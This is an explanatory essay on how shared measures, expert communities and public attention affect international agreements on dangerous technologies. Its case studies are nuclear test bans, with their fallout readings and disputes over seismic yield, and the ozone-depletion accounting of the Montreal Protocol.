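# Shared metrics and public attention in international responses to technology risks

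## How a shared measure, expert agreement and public attention could help states agree

International agreements on dangerous technologies limit activities such as producing a chemical, testing a weapon or releasing a gas. To reach one, governments have to agree on what counts as dangerous, how much of it to allow, and how each will know whether the others comply. They can settle much of this with a numerical measure for some technologies, but nobody has found a measure that works this way for others.

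A treaty can require its members to halve production of a listed chemical. Factories measure their output in tonnes, so a country that made 10,000 tonnes in the baseline year may now make 5,000. The ozone treaty works broadly in this way. This approach would not work for a 50% cut in "dangerous research", because nobody could say what to halve. A government might close half its laboratories but keep the most hazardous one, or run half as many experiments but make each of them riskier. Sometimes even the boundary of the field is unclear. Synthetic biology covers the targeted design or re-engineering of living things, and the political scientist Florian Rabitz (2025) notes in *A theory of international technology regulation* that the people involved struggle to distinguish it from conventional genetic engineering.

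A shared metric is a quantity that the parties to a problem agree to measure in the same way, such as body temperature in degrees. A threshold is a value of a metric at which a danger begins or a rule starts to apply, such as a speed limit. A standard is an agreed procedure or specification for measuring, testing or reporting. For example, nurses measure blood pressure with the patient seated and the arm at heart height. Without this standard, two nurses could honestly report different readings for the same person. Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement.

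Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts, such as the agreement that smoking causes lung cancer. An assessment body often records it. Public salience is how much attention and importance the public gives an issue. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) distinguish it from belief. For example, nearly everyone believes that house fires kill, but few people think about it until a house on their own street burns. A dual-use technology has both beneficial civilian uses and seriously harmful ones. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is a fertiliser that bombers have used as an explosive.

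### What a measure can do

Governments can use a metric to express their obligations, compare their contributions, verify one another's conduct and inform the public about the current situation, but a single metric rarely serves all four purposes well.

Suppose several countries fish the same stock of cod and agree to limit the tonnes that each brings ashore. Each country can carry out this obligation because its fisheries ministry can count landings and stop them. But the countries will argue over how to compare their limits. A large country will want tonnes per head, and a country with an old fishing fleet will want shares based on past catches. Inspectors can verify the tonnage at the quayside but not at sea, where crews may throw fish overboard before anyone weighs them. Voters can also learn little from the tonnage about whether the cod are recovering, because landings fall both when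 boats limit their fishing and when there is nothing left to catch.

Agreements often end up with several measures, or with one that serves some purposes badly, because each purpose has different requirements. An obligation needs a quantity that a government controls. A fair comparison needs a scale that covers different kinds of contribution, which usually takes a conversion rule that involves some value judgements. Verification needs a quantity that outsiders can observe without relying on the goodwill of the state they are checking. The public needs a measure that it understands and that follows the harm itself.

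Much depends on whether the measure tracks inputs, the activities they make possible, or the harms that result. In cod fishing, the number of boats is an input, tonnes landed measure the activity, and the decline of the stock is the harm. With a dangerous technology, the inputs are materials, equipment, money and skilled people; the activities are production runs, tests and experiments; and the harms are deaths, illness and damage.

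Negotiators favour limits on inputs because many inputs are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering for the research organisation RAND. He concluded that non-physical assets are far harder to govern, and that effective models tend to focus on physical ones. But inputs measure danger only indirectly. Just as a better net catches more fish per boat, a better method can make the same equipment more dangerous, so a limit on inputs becomes less effective over time unless someone revises it.

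Measures of harm come closest to what people care about, but they become available late. Rabitz quotes a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy: while a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and by the time they are clear, control has become costly and slow. For rare catastrophes, past harms may not indicate the risk at all. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, points out that almost eight decades without nuclear war give only weak confidence that the risk in a given decade is extremely low. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of eighty years without nuclear war would still be about 45%, yet the chance of such a war at some point in a thousand years would exceed 99.99%.

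### Why states hold back

Even with a perfect measure, governments would have reasons to cheat. The cod fishers face a collective-action problem. Every country gains if they all limit their catch, but each gains more if only the others do. If they all keep fishing freely for this reason, the stock collapses and every country is worse off than under a limit.

A coordination game is easier to solve because each party wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. Landowners who need a sea wall along a low coast are in this position. A gap in the wall would flood all of them, so none gains by leaving one. Each wants to know how high to build and whether the neighbours are building too.

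A shared measure helps both groups, but it helps the landowners more. A mark on a post may be nearly enough for them. An agreed way of weighing cod exposes cheating among the fishers but doesn't remove the temptation, so they also need inspection and some penalty. If everyone knew of a threshold of danger and believed in it, the fishers' situation might become more like the landowners'. Economists have tested this idea in experiments on climate bargaining.

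Rabitz argues that technology makes the collective-action problem worse in its early years for two reasons. Only a few countries can build and profit from a new technology, so they see mostly benefits while others see mostly risks. Uncertainty about the science, engineering and economics also leads governments to different estimates of what a rule would cost them. He cites an argument that this uncertainty gives states a pretext to defect as well. Better measurement should bring the estimates closer together and weaken the pretext, but it cannot change which countries have the capacity to build the technology.

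Both difficulties ease with time. But Rabitz argues that, as they ease, firms, ministries and existing rules grow up around the technology and make change harder. In nuclear power, his main example of a mature technology, states did adopt binding safety rules, but these largely codified and slightly extended softer rules that states already had. An adequate measure that arrives early may therefore achieve more than a good one that arrives thirty years late.

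Most real negotiations mix the two situations. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) treated conflict and common interest together, since rivals may all prefer some agreement to none and still disagree about which one. He used the idea of a focal point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it, to explain how they settle. A summary by the American Economic Association gives the example of two friends who have lost each other in New York without a phone and might both think to go to Grand Central Station. The station doesn't have to be the most convenient place, as long as it stands out and each friend expects the other to notice that it does. Schelling saw the same logic in war, where a retreating army can stop at a river without making others expect it to retreat further.

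In treaty-making, zero, a half, a round number or a unit already in use could serve as a focal point, though it is uncertain how much this would help states agree. The evidence is good for pure coordination games, where every solution pays all the players equally. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* reports that researchers have widely replicated and extended Schelling's informal experiments. The American Economic Association describes a 2014 study in which Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui had people bargain with and without focal points, but the stakes were low. In disarmament talks, a government that stands to lose a weapon or an industry has stronger reasons to hold out for a different number.

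### Experts and public attention

Somebody has to propose the measure and persuade governments that it is meaningful. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of *International Organization*, gave the leading account of how experts do this through networks he called epistemic communities. Their members are professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They share values, beliefs about cause and effect, criteria for valid knowledge, and a policy project.

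The mechanism begins with uncertainty, often after a shock. Ministers who face an unfamiliar problem may not know what their country's interest is, let alone how to pursue it. They turn to specialists, who explain the causes, outline the likely results of different policies and point out who would gain and lose. A government may then revise its view of its own interests and press other governments to do the same. If the specialists also gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their framing of the problem can outlast the crisis. Haas lists identifying salient points for negotiation among the things such experts do, which is close to saying that they supply the focal points.

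He also offers a way to tell an epistemic community from a lobby. He argues that experts in an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. This test is demanding, and real communities do not fit the definition neatly. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American community with a key role in spreading nuclear arms control ideas, but describes it as a collection of factions with common ground against shared rivals.

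Haas accepts that the international distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow experts' preferences. Leaders may also consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, to spread the blame if it fails, or to find grounds for waiting. A harder problem is that most of the research covered only groups of scientists and single case studies, as Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. Researchers cannot tell from a single success whether governments would have agreed without the scientists. Haas's contributors tried to address this by comparing policymakers' beliefs over time, and by comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not.

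Public attention could push governments to act on what experts tell them, if it lasts. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) argued that in American domestic affairs it usually does not. In his "issue-attention cycle", a problem at first worries mainly experts and advocates. A crisis then alarms the wider public, which is initially enthusiastic about solving it. As people come to see what a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines, and the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (Downs, quoted in Cahn). Downs thought that public perception of most crises followed this cycle more than changes in real conditions. A measured problem may therefore be getting worse while the public loses interest in it.

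Public attention can still be useful even if it fades as Downs's cycle predicts. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found that organisational activity on an issue peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. An agency created during a burst of alarm can outlast it. Critics fault Downs for neglecting how new institutions can keep an issue alive, and for ignoring how one issue raises or suppresses attention to another. His model also concerns domestic problems in one country. Treaties take years and need several governments to agree at once, so a negotiation that opens at the height of public alarm may well end after attention has faded.

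### The case for interests and power

A simpler explanation leaves out experts and public attention. On this view, governments decide what they want based on their interests, the costs and their relative power, then choose a measure to write the bargain down. Trager argues that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He says states could ban chemical and biological weapons more easily because some powerful countries thought them less effective than other weapons they had, which also made it less essential to monitor compliance. Only the chemical treaty has a monitoring component, which he attributes to governments rating chemical weapons as more effective on the battlefield. This difference is notable evidence for the interest-based view, but it isn't decisive, because chemicals are also easier to count than microbes, which multiply.

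Rabitz describes a pattern across several fields. States with nuclear weapons tend to oppose disarmament initiatives that other states favour. Strong cyber powers are less supportive of controls than weak ones, and countries with large agricultural biotechnology industries want lighter rules than countries without them. An observer could predict all these positions from capability alone. Parties can also dispute which metric to use, as the cod fishers did when each preferred the formula that gave them more fish.

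The rival accounts lead to different expectations about timing. If the experts and their measure came first, and a government then gave up a position that its industry or armed forces had defended, its earlier interests would not explain the change. If the measure came only after a cheap substitute had appeared, or after generals had lost interest in the weapon, the experts probably contributed little beyond useful drafting. Many cases will fall between these two, because a finding about harm can change what a state takes its interests to be.

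Five questions make it possible to compare cases as different as nuclear fallout and artificial intelligence. Did governments measure an input, an activity or a harm? Who accepted the measure, and did they include the states with the most to lose? Could a rival check the figure without trusting the state that reported it? Did the public care about the issue during the negotiations, or merely hold an opinion on it? What else explains the result? The last question is the hardest to answer from successes alone, because a workable measure, confident experts, an alarmed public and an easy alternative may all be present at once. A ban that states signed without an agreed measure, or a sound measure that led to no agreement, is better evidence of what measurement contributes.

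## Nuclear tests: fallout readings and disputed yields

Between 1945 and 1963 the nuclear powers exploded hundreds of bombs in the open air. In 1963 governments banned tests everywhere except underground, and in 1974 they limited the size of underground tests. In 1996 they agreed to ban all nuclear explosions, but that ban has never come into force.

Two measurements mattered in this history, which scholars still mine for lessons, including those behind the 43 works on AI governance that Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed. One was the radioactivity that tests left in milk and children's teeth. The other was yield, the energy that a bomb releases. Yield is given in kilotons, where one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15. (Inspectors who guard nuclear material against theft or misuse count kilograms of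 plutonium and uranium instead.)

### Strontium-90 in milk and teeth

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into fragments, including strontium-90, which loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. Open-air tests threw it high into the atmosphere, and rain brought it down on pasture thousands of kilometres away. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, cows that ate the grass passed some of it into their milk, and children who drank the milk built it into their bones and teeth.

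Scientists reported strontium-90 as radioactivity per gram of calcium, so they could compare milk, bone and teeth on one scale. Milk showed what people were taking in that month. Baby teeth recorded earlier exposure, because a tooth keeps strontium from when it formed, around birth, and the child sheds it six or more years later. In their booklet *Baby Tooth Survey*, the organisers of a survey in St. Louis called the teeth that children were then shedding an irreplaceable source of information.

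The organisers belonged to the Greater St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of local scientists and citizens. Louise Reiss directed the collection. Volunteers held "Tooth Roundups" in schools and catalogued tens of thousands of teeth a year, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. In 1959 the US Public Health Service awarded large grants for a laboratory at Washington University's dental school, which opened in 1961. The staff crushed the teeth and measured them inside a shield of two steel plates from an old battleship, because steel made before the atomic age contains no fallout.

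The survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and almost 300,000 by its end in 1970, according to the Becker Medical Library at Washington University. The library says the laboratory analysed them all, but the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand* reports that 320,000 were collected and about 100,000 were never used. Strontium-90 levels in the teeth rose and fell with the pace of testing. The library reports a 100-fold rise for children born between 1945 and 1965, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports a 50-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963. Both figures can be right, since there was almost no strontium-90 to find in 1945.

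These readings measured exposure. A parent could learn that a child's teeth held fifty times more strontium-90 than an older cousin's, but not whether the child was likely to fall ill, and the survey included no follow-up. Even so, the readings gave people a figure for how much of an invisible pollutant was in local children. Groups in New York, the Gulf states, Canada and Germany copied the survey.

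### Why governments agreed in 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

The dates are hard to reconcile with the claim in The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) that the tooth survey "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign the treaty. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had already opened test ban talks and stopped testing in 1958, before the collection was under way, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the year the laboratory opened. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) claim more modestly that the results played an important role in ratification. The physician Eric Reiss did present the results to the Senate in support of the treaty, but many other things also influenced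 the senators' votes. Mangano is also not neutral, since he works with the research group that now owns the leftover teeth.

Public concern about fallout in general is a more plausible cause of the 1963 test ban treaty than the St. Louis survey. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protest then grew in several countries. But by early 1963, nine years of protest had led to a pause in testing but no treaty.

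The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 explains the timing better. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war, and both wanted an agreement that would show they could work together. A partial ban also restricted them little, because both had just finished large series of open-air tests and could go on developing weapons underground. It was more restrictive for countries with younger nuclear programmes. France and China, which had most to lose, refused to sign.

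Measurement also affected the outcome. Each side could detect the other's open-air tests from a distance by sampling the air for debris. Underground tests were harder to identify because small ones looked like earthquakes. Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell the two apart, but Moscow regarded inspection as a cover for spying. Seismologists also disagreed about how large underground explosions were. They had based their first formula on chemical blasts and a single nuclear test in Nevada, and later tests suggested it was wrong. That dispute was one reason the early talks on a complete ban failed. In 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and banned only the kinds they could already verify.

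The crisis probably explains why the treaty came in 1963, and fear of fallout does more to explain its contents. Leaders who wanted only a gesture of goodwill had other options, such as the telegraph hotline between Washington and Moscow that they agreed to set up in June of that year, but they chose to end the kind of test that was putting strontium-90 into milk.

### Testing moves underground

The treaty reduced fallout, the problem that the public could see. Strontium-90 in milk fell within a few years, and protest against testing died down in the United States, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. But the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and Alvarez and Mangano concede that the treaty did not slow the nuclear buildup.

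Public attention could still return when underground tests leaked radioactive material into the air, as two Soviet tests did in 1989. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how a grassroots movement then formed to close the test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Its leader won a seat in the Soviet parliament, and the last test there took place in October 1989. Hundreds of earlier explosions at the site had led to no comparable movement, although people in the Soviet Union had far less freedom to protest before the late 1980s.

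Public alarm had little to do with the next treaty. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev could not agree on limits for missiles and bombers, but they wanted their Moscow summit to produce an agreement. On 3 July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons.

The 150-kiloton threshold came from the US defence department's minimum, not from a level of danger. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger raised the offer overnight after hearing that the defence secretary would accept no less than 150. Van der Vink and Paine add that monitors could have checked any of the three limits from outside the testing country, and that Washington most likely chose the highest because it disturbed the American weapons programme least. According to a delegate's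 memoir, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the delegations had left the figure to their leaders, and the delegate expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons, the sort of round numbers that Schelling's idea of a focal point would suggest.

The limit also didn't take effect until 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger warheads first. The director of an American weapons laboratory later testified that the United States had collected the data it needed for its next generation of missiles.

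### Reading a yield from an earthquake scale

A state that wants to check the 150-kiloton limit from abroad has to work backwards from the shaking of the ground. Seismologists first measure the P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and arrive first. They take the height of the wave at many stations, correct for distance, and average the results into a body-wave magnitude, written mb. The scale is logarithmic, so each whole step means waves ten times as high. They then convert magnitude to yield with a formula based on explosions of known size:

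mb = a + b log10(Y)

Here Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a sets the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b sets how fast the magnitude grows with yield. Both depend on the rock.

The United States knew the yields of its own tests, most of them in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explained that Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, stands on old, cold, solid rock that transmits these waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger seismic magnitude there than in Nevada.

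Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published constants for both sites, for explosions in hard rock below the water table:

- Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)
- Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y)

A Soviet test at exactly the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08 (4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, where 2.18 is the logarithm of 150). An analyst who knows only the Nevada formula would subtract 3.92 from 6.08 and divide by 0.81, which gives 2.67, the logarithm of 467. The analyst would therefore estimate the yield of a legal test at 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

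Analysts subtract a "bias correction" from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. Small changes in the correction greatly change the estimated yield because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. The readings below are all for the same 150-kiloton explosion.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Yield on the Nevada formula |
|---|---|
| none | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
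| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

This example uses constants for Semipalatinsk that seismologists did not publish until 1992. In the 1970s, the Americans had no Soviet explosion of confirmed yield to work from, but one of their own tests had shown that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields elsewhere. In 1965 they had exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, where the rock also transmits P waves well, and the formula gave 300 kilotons.

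### Accusations of cheating

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests began to report yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests near the limit would look like violations.

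Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 and argued that 0.45 was right for Semipalatinsk. They reached 0.45 independently from surface waves, which mostly travel above the hot rock and so are little affected by the difference between the sites, and from the travel times of P waves, which also slow down in hot rock.

From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* sided with the government, arguing that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and had thereby made tests of around 300 kilotons legal by assumption. The Alaskan test had shown that the difference between the sites was real, though the suspicion was reasonable in principle, since a government that wants to save a treaty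 has a motive to choose a lenient formula.

The accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site grew markedly about two years after the limit took effect, which could mean that the Soviets had tested up to 150 kilotons at first and then exceeded the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment offered other explanations, such as a decision to move larger tests there from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

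The dispute was partly about what the uncertainty in yield estimates meant. Officials described American estimates as accurate to "a factor of two". For a 150-kiloton explosion, this means that 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300, treating the whole range as an opportunity to cheat. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and about the same chance of measuring more than 600. A country that cheated could not control the direction of the error, and each further test would make exposure more likely. The accuracy was also better than officials claimed, because seismologists can combine three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, to get an estimate accurate to a factor of 1.5.

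The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 and found that about 10, depending on the method, had a best estimate above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many exceeded it. This would be expected if both countries often tested close to the limit, because about half of such tests will measure slightly high. The office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

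Some doubt remains about whether the Soviets slightly exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Even with their larger correction, Evernden and Marsh put the average of the five biggest recent tests at about 175 kilotons. They thought the rock or small errors in the formula might explain the excess, and did not take it as proof of cheating. The two most useful defences of Soviet compliance are also less independent than they look. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had supported American scientists in setting up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Still, Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that designed American warheads, also concluded from the statistics that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

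### Each side measures at the other's site

Correcting the bias required measuring at least one Soviet explosion at the test site. Anyone who knew both the true yield and the magnitude could calculate the constant for that site and use it to re-estimate the yield of every earlier test there. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after both sides had ratified it. The Senate hesitated to ratify partly because it doubted the measurements, so for years the exchange that could have improved them did not take place.

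The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments measure how fast it shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave. The administration claimed accuracy to a factor of 1.3, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that seismic methods could match this at a calibrated site. When the yield is near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons.

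In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Papers at the Reagan Library (1988) date the Nevada test to 17 August and the Semipalatinsk test to 14 September. CORRTEX, the method the Americans preferred, reportedly put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while Soviet seismologists measured it from a distance at 140, within the limit. American officials said that the test had been below the threshold and that neither side had a problem with it, thereby accepting a margin of error that their government had held against Moscow for most of the decade.

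On the day of the second test, the White House nevertheless said that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective (Reagan Library). Negotiators wrote new verification rules, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says include seismic monitoring of all tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September 1990, and the treaty took effect on 11 December, sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it.

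The experiment gave both governments agreed facts and a way to retreat from old positions, but the Cold War was ending at the same time, so better measurement alone may not explain why the dispute ended. Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification had never been the main obstacle. They quote a former Pentagon official who said that some colleagues regarded the limits of CORRTEX as virtues. The method works only where the host announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect a secret one. Time spent on it delayed talks on a complete ban, which the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed. On this account, the scientific disagreement helped hide a political one, and would have mattered less to a government that wanted the treaty.

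### A ban on explosions of any size

Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, states promise not to carry out any nuclear explosion. A complete ban avoids the haggling that produced the 150-kiloton limit, but it is harder to verify. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that there would always be some yield below which seismologists could not monitor with high confidence. It said a ban might still be worth having if the benefits outweighed the harm from undetected tests.

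The treaty's organisation in Vienna runs a monitoring network with a planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations record waves in the ground, some record sound in the oceans and the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The organisation says the network can detect explosions of about half a kiloton (500 tonnes of TNT) or more anywhere in the world. Smaller explosions can be detected in some places. Ringdal (1989) estimated that a single array of instruments in Norway could detect Semipalatinsk explosions of 0.1 kiloton or less if the bomb was in close contact with the rock. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was less than a kiloton.

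In the early 1990s seismologists worried that mine blasts would overwhelm the monitoring system, because industry sets off thousands of large ones every year. Khalturin and colleagues found that only about a hundredth as many blasts were detectable as that reasoning implied. Miners fire many small charges in sequence, so most of their blasts shake the ground very little. Deliberate concealment is a harder problem, because a tester can muffle the waves by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity. Seismologists call this decoupling, and a fully decoupled explosion of around five kilotons might register a magnitude of only 3 to 3.5.

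States also dispute what "zero yield" means, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States takes it to rule out any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, growing chain reaction. This reading allows "subcritical" experiments, which use explosives on plutonium without setting off such a reaction. An experiment just past that point might release as much energy as a few kilograms of TNT or less, inside a steel vessel, and distant seismometers would not detect it. American officials have said since 2019 that Russia has probably carried out experiments of this kind, which Russia denies. Some people would make the ban verifiable by allowing tests up to a small, detectable yield, but that would permit experiments that the zero standard forbids.

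The monitoring network works well, but the test-ban treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors or research programmes in the 1990s, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the US position. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted both the monitoring and the country's ability to keep its warheads reliable without tests. Better detection addresses only the doubt about monitoring, not India's complaint that the treaty lets the established nuclear powers keep their arsenals, or Pakistan's unwillingness to join before India does.

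On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the plans were for system tests without nuclear explosions. Trump said that Russia and China were testing secretly, and President Putin asked his officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, responded that an explosive test by any state would be harmful and destabilising, and that its monitoring network was ready to detect one.

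In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made a more specific accusation. He told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. China denied this. Floyd replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that later analysis had not changed the finding. Another American official then cited a signal of magnitude 2.75 at a station in Kazakhstan. The organisation confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, but said they were far below the level at which it could identify a test, and the data alone could not show their cause.

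The two sides could disagree about the same signal because several kinds of event could have produced it. With the Semipalatinsk constants, the yield formula converts a magnitude of 2.75 to about five tonnes of TNT in solid rock, although it was meant for much larger explosions and a different site. A decoupled explosion of several hundred tonnes could produce a similar signal, as could a small natural tremor. Inspectors on the ground might be able to tell these apart, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

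## Ozone depletion: one index for many chemicals

The ozone layer is the part of the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where ozone gas absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the industrial chemicals that destroy it. The negotiators needed a single measure for several chemicals that deplete ozone to different degrees, whereas the test-ban negotiators had argued over how to determine a bomb's yield.

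Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the main cause of ozone depletion. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents because they don't burn or poison people. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one of an ozone molecule's three oxygen atoms, leaving ordinary oxygen. When the chlorine and the oxygen atom it took meet a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms bond and release the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. Bromine, found in the fire-fighting gases called halons, destroys even more ozone per atom.

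### Counting in ODP-tonnes

Ozone-depleting potential (ODP) is the ozone loss that a tonne of a chemical causes, divided by the loss from a tonne of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, so CFC-11 has an ODP of 1. The Montreal Protocol lists 0.8 for CFC-113, a solvent, and 10 for halon 1301, so a tonne of that halon counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* gives the treaty's rule for turning these values into a national figure. Officials multiply the tonnes of each chemical by its ODP and add up the results within each group of chemicals. They do this for production, imports and exports, then combine the three:

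consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a country makes 120 tonnes of CFC-11 in the baseline year, exports 20 tonnes of it, and imports 100 tonnes of CFC-113. It has consumed 100 tonnes of each chemical. Weighted by their ozone-depletion potentials (1.0 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113), its total is 100 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.8, or 180 ODP-tonnes. A 50% cut leaves it 90 ODP-tonnes, which it can split between the two chemicals however it likes. It could keep 50 tonnes of each (50 + 40), 90 tonnes of CFC-11 alone, or 112.5 tonnes of CFC-113 alone.

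Countries could choose which CFCs to cut, which made the reduction cheaper because each could start with those it found easiest to replace. Japanese electronics firms, for example, cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and had no ready alternative, but Japan could keep more of it by cutting other CFCs faster. The treaty put halons in a separate group, so no country could keep its halons by making extra cuts to CFCs.

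"Consumption" in this sense measures the chemicals that factories make and that cross borders, rather than those that escape into the air. The CFCs in a refrigerator built in 1985 might leak in 2005, but they count towards the total for 1985. Governments could accept an obligation to limit consumption because they could control it through a few factories and their own customs officers.

An ODP is a modelled estimate, and scientists revise it as the models improve. The treaty's listed values change only when its members agree to change them. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, for example, lowered the value for the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. A new model therefore does not change a country's obligations by itself, but the treaty can lag behind the science.

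### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. Researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only three years earlier, estimating that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 7,000 more cases a year. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes the response in the United States, which then used nearly half the world's CFCs. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told senators that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". Consumers nevertheless quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the government banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays, and production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%.

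Most European governments declined to follow the American ban on CFC aerosol sprays. Their publics were relatively indifferent, and Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs. American policy weakened after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. In 1982, American delegates said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they now knew. From 1983, Washington asked other countries to adopt the same aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing.

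In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from their station at Halley Bay. Springtime ozone there had fallen by about 40% since the 1950s. Nobody had predicted this, and satellite data soon showed that the region of very low ozone covered much of Antarctica.

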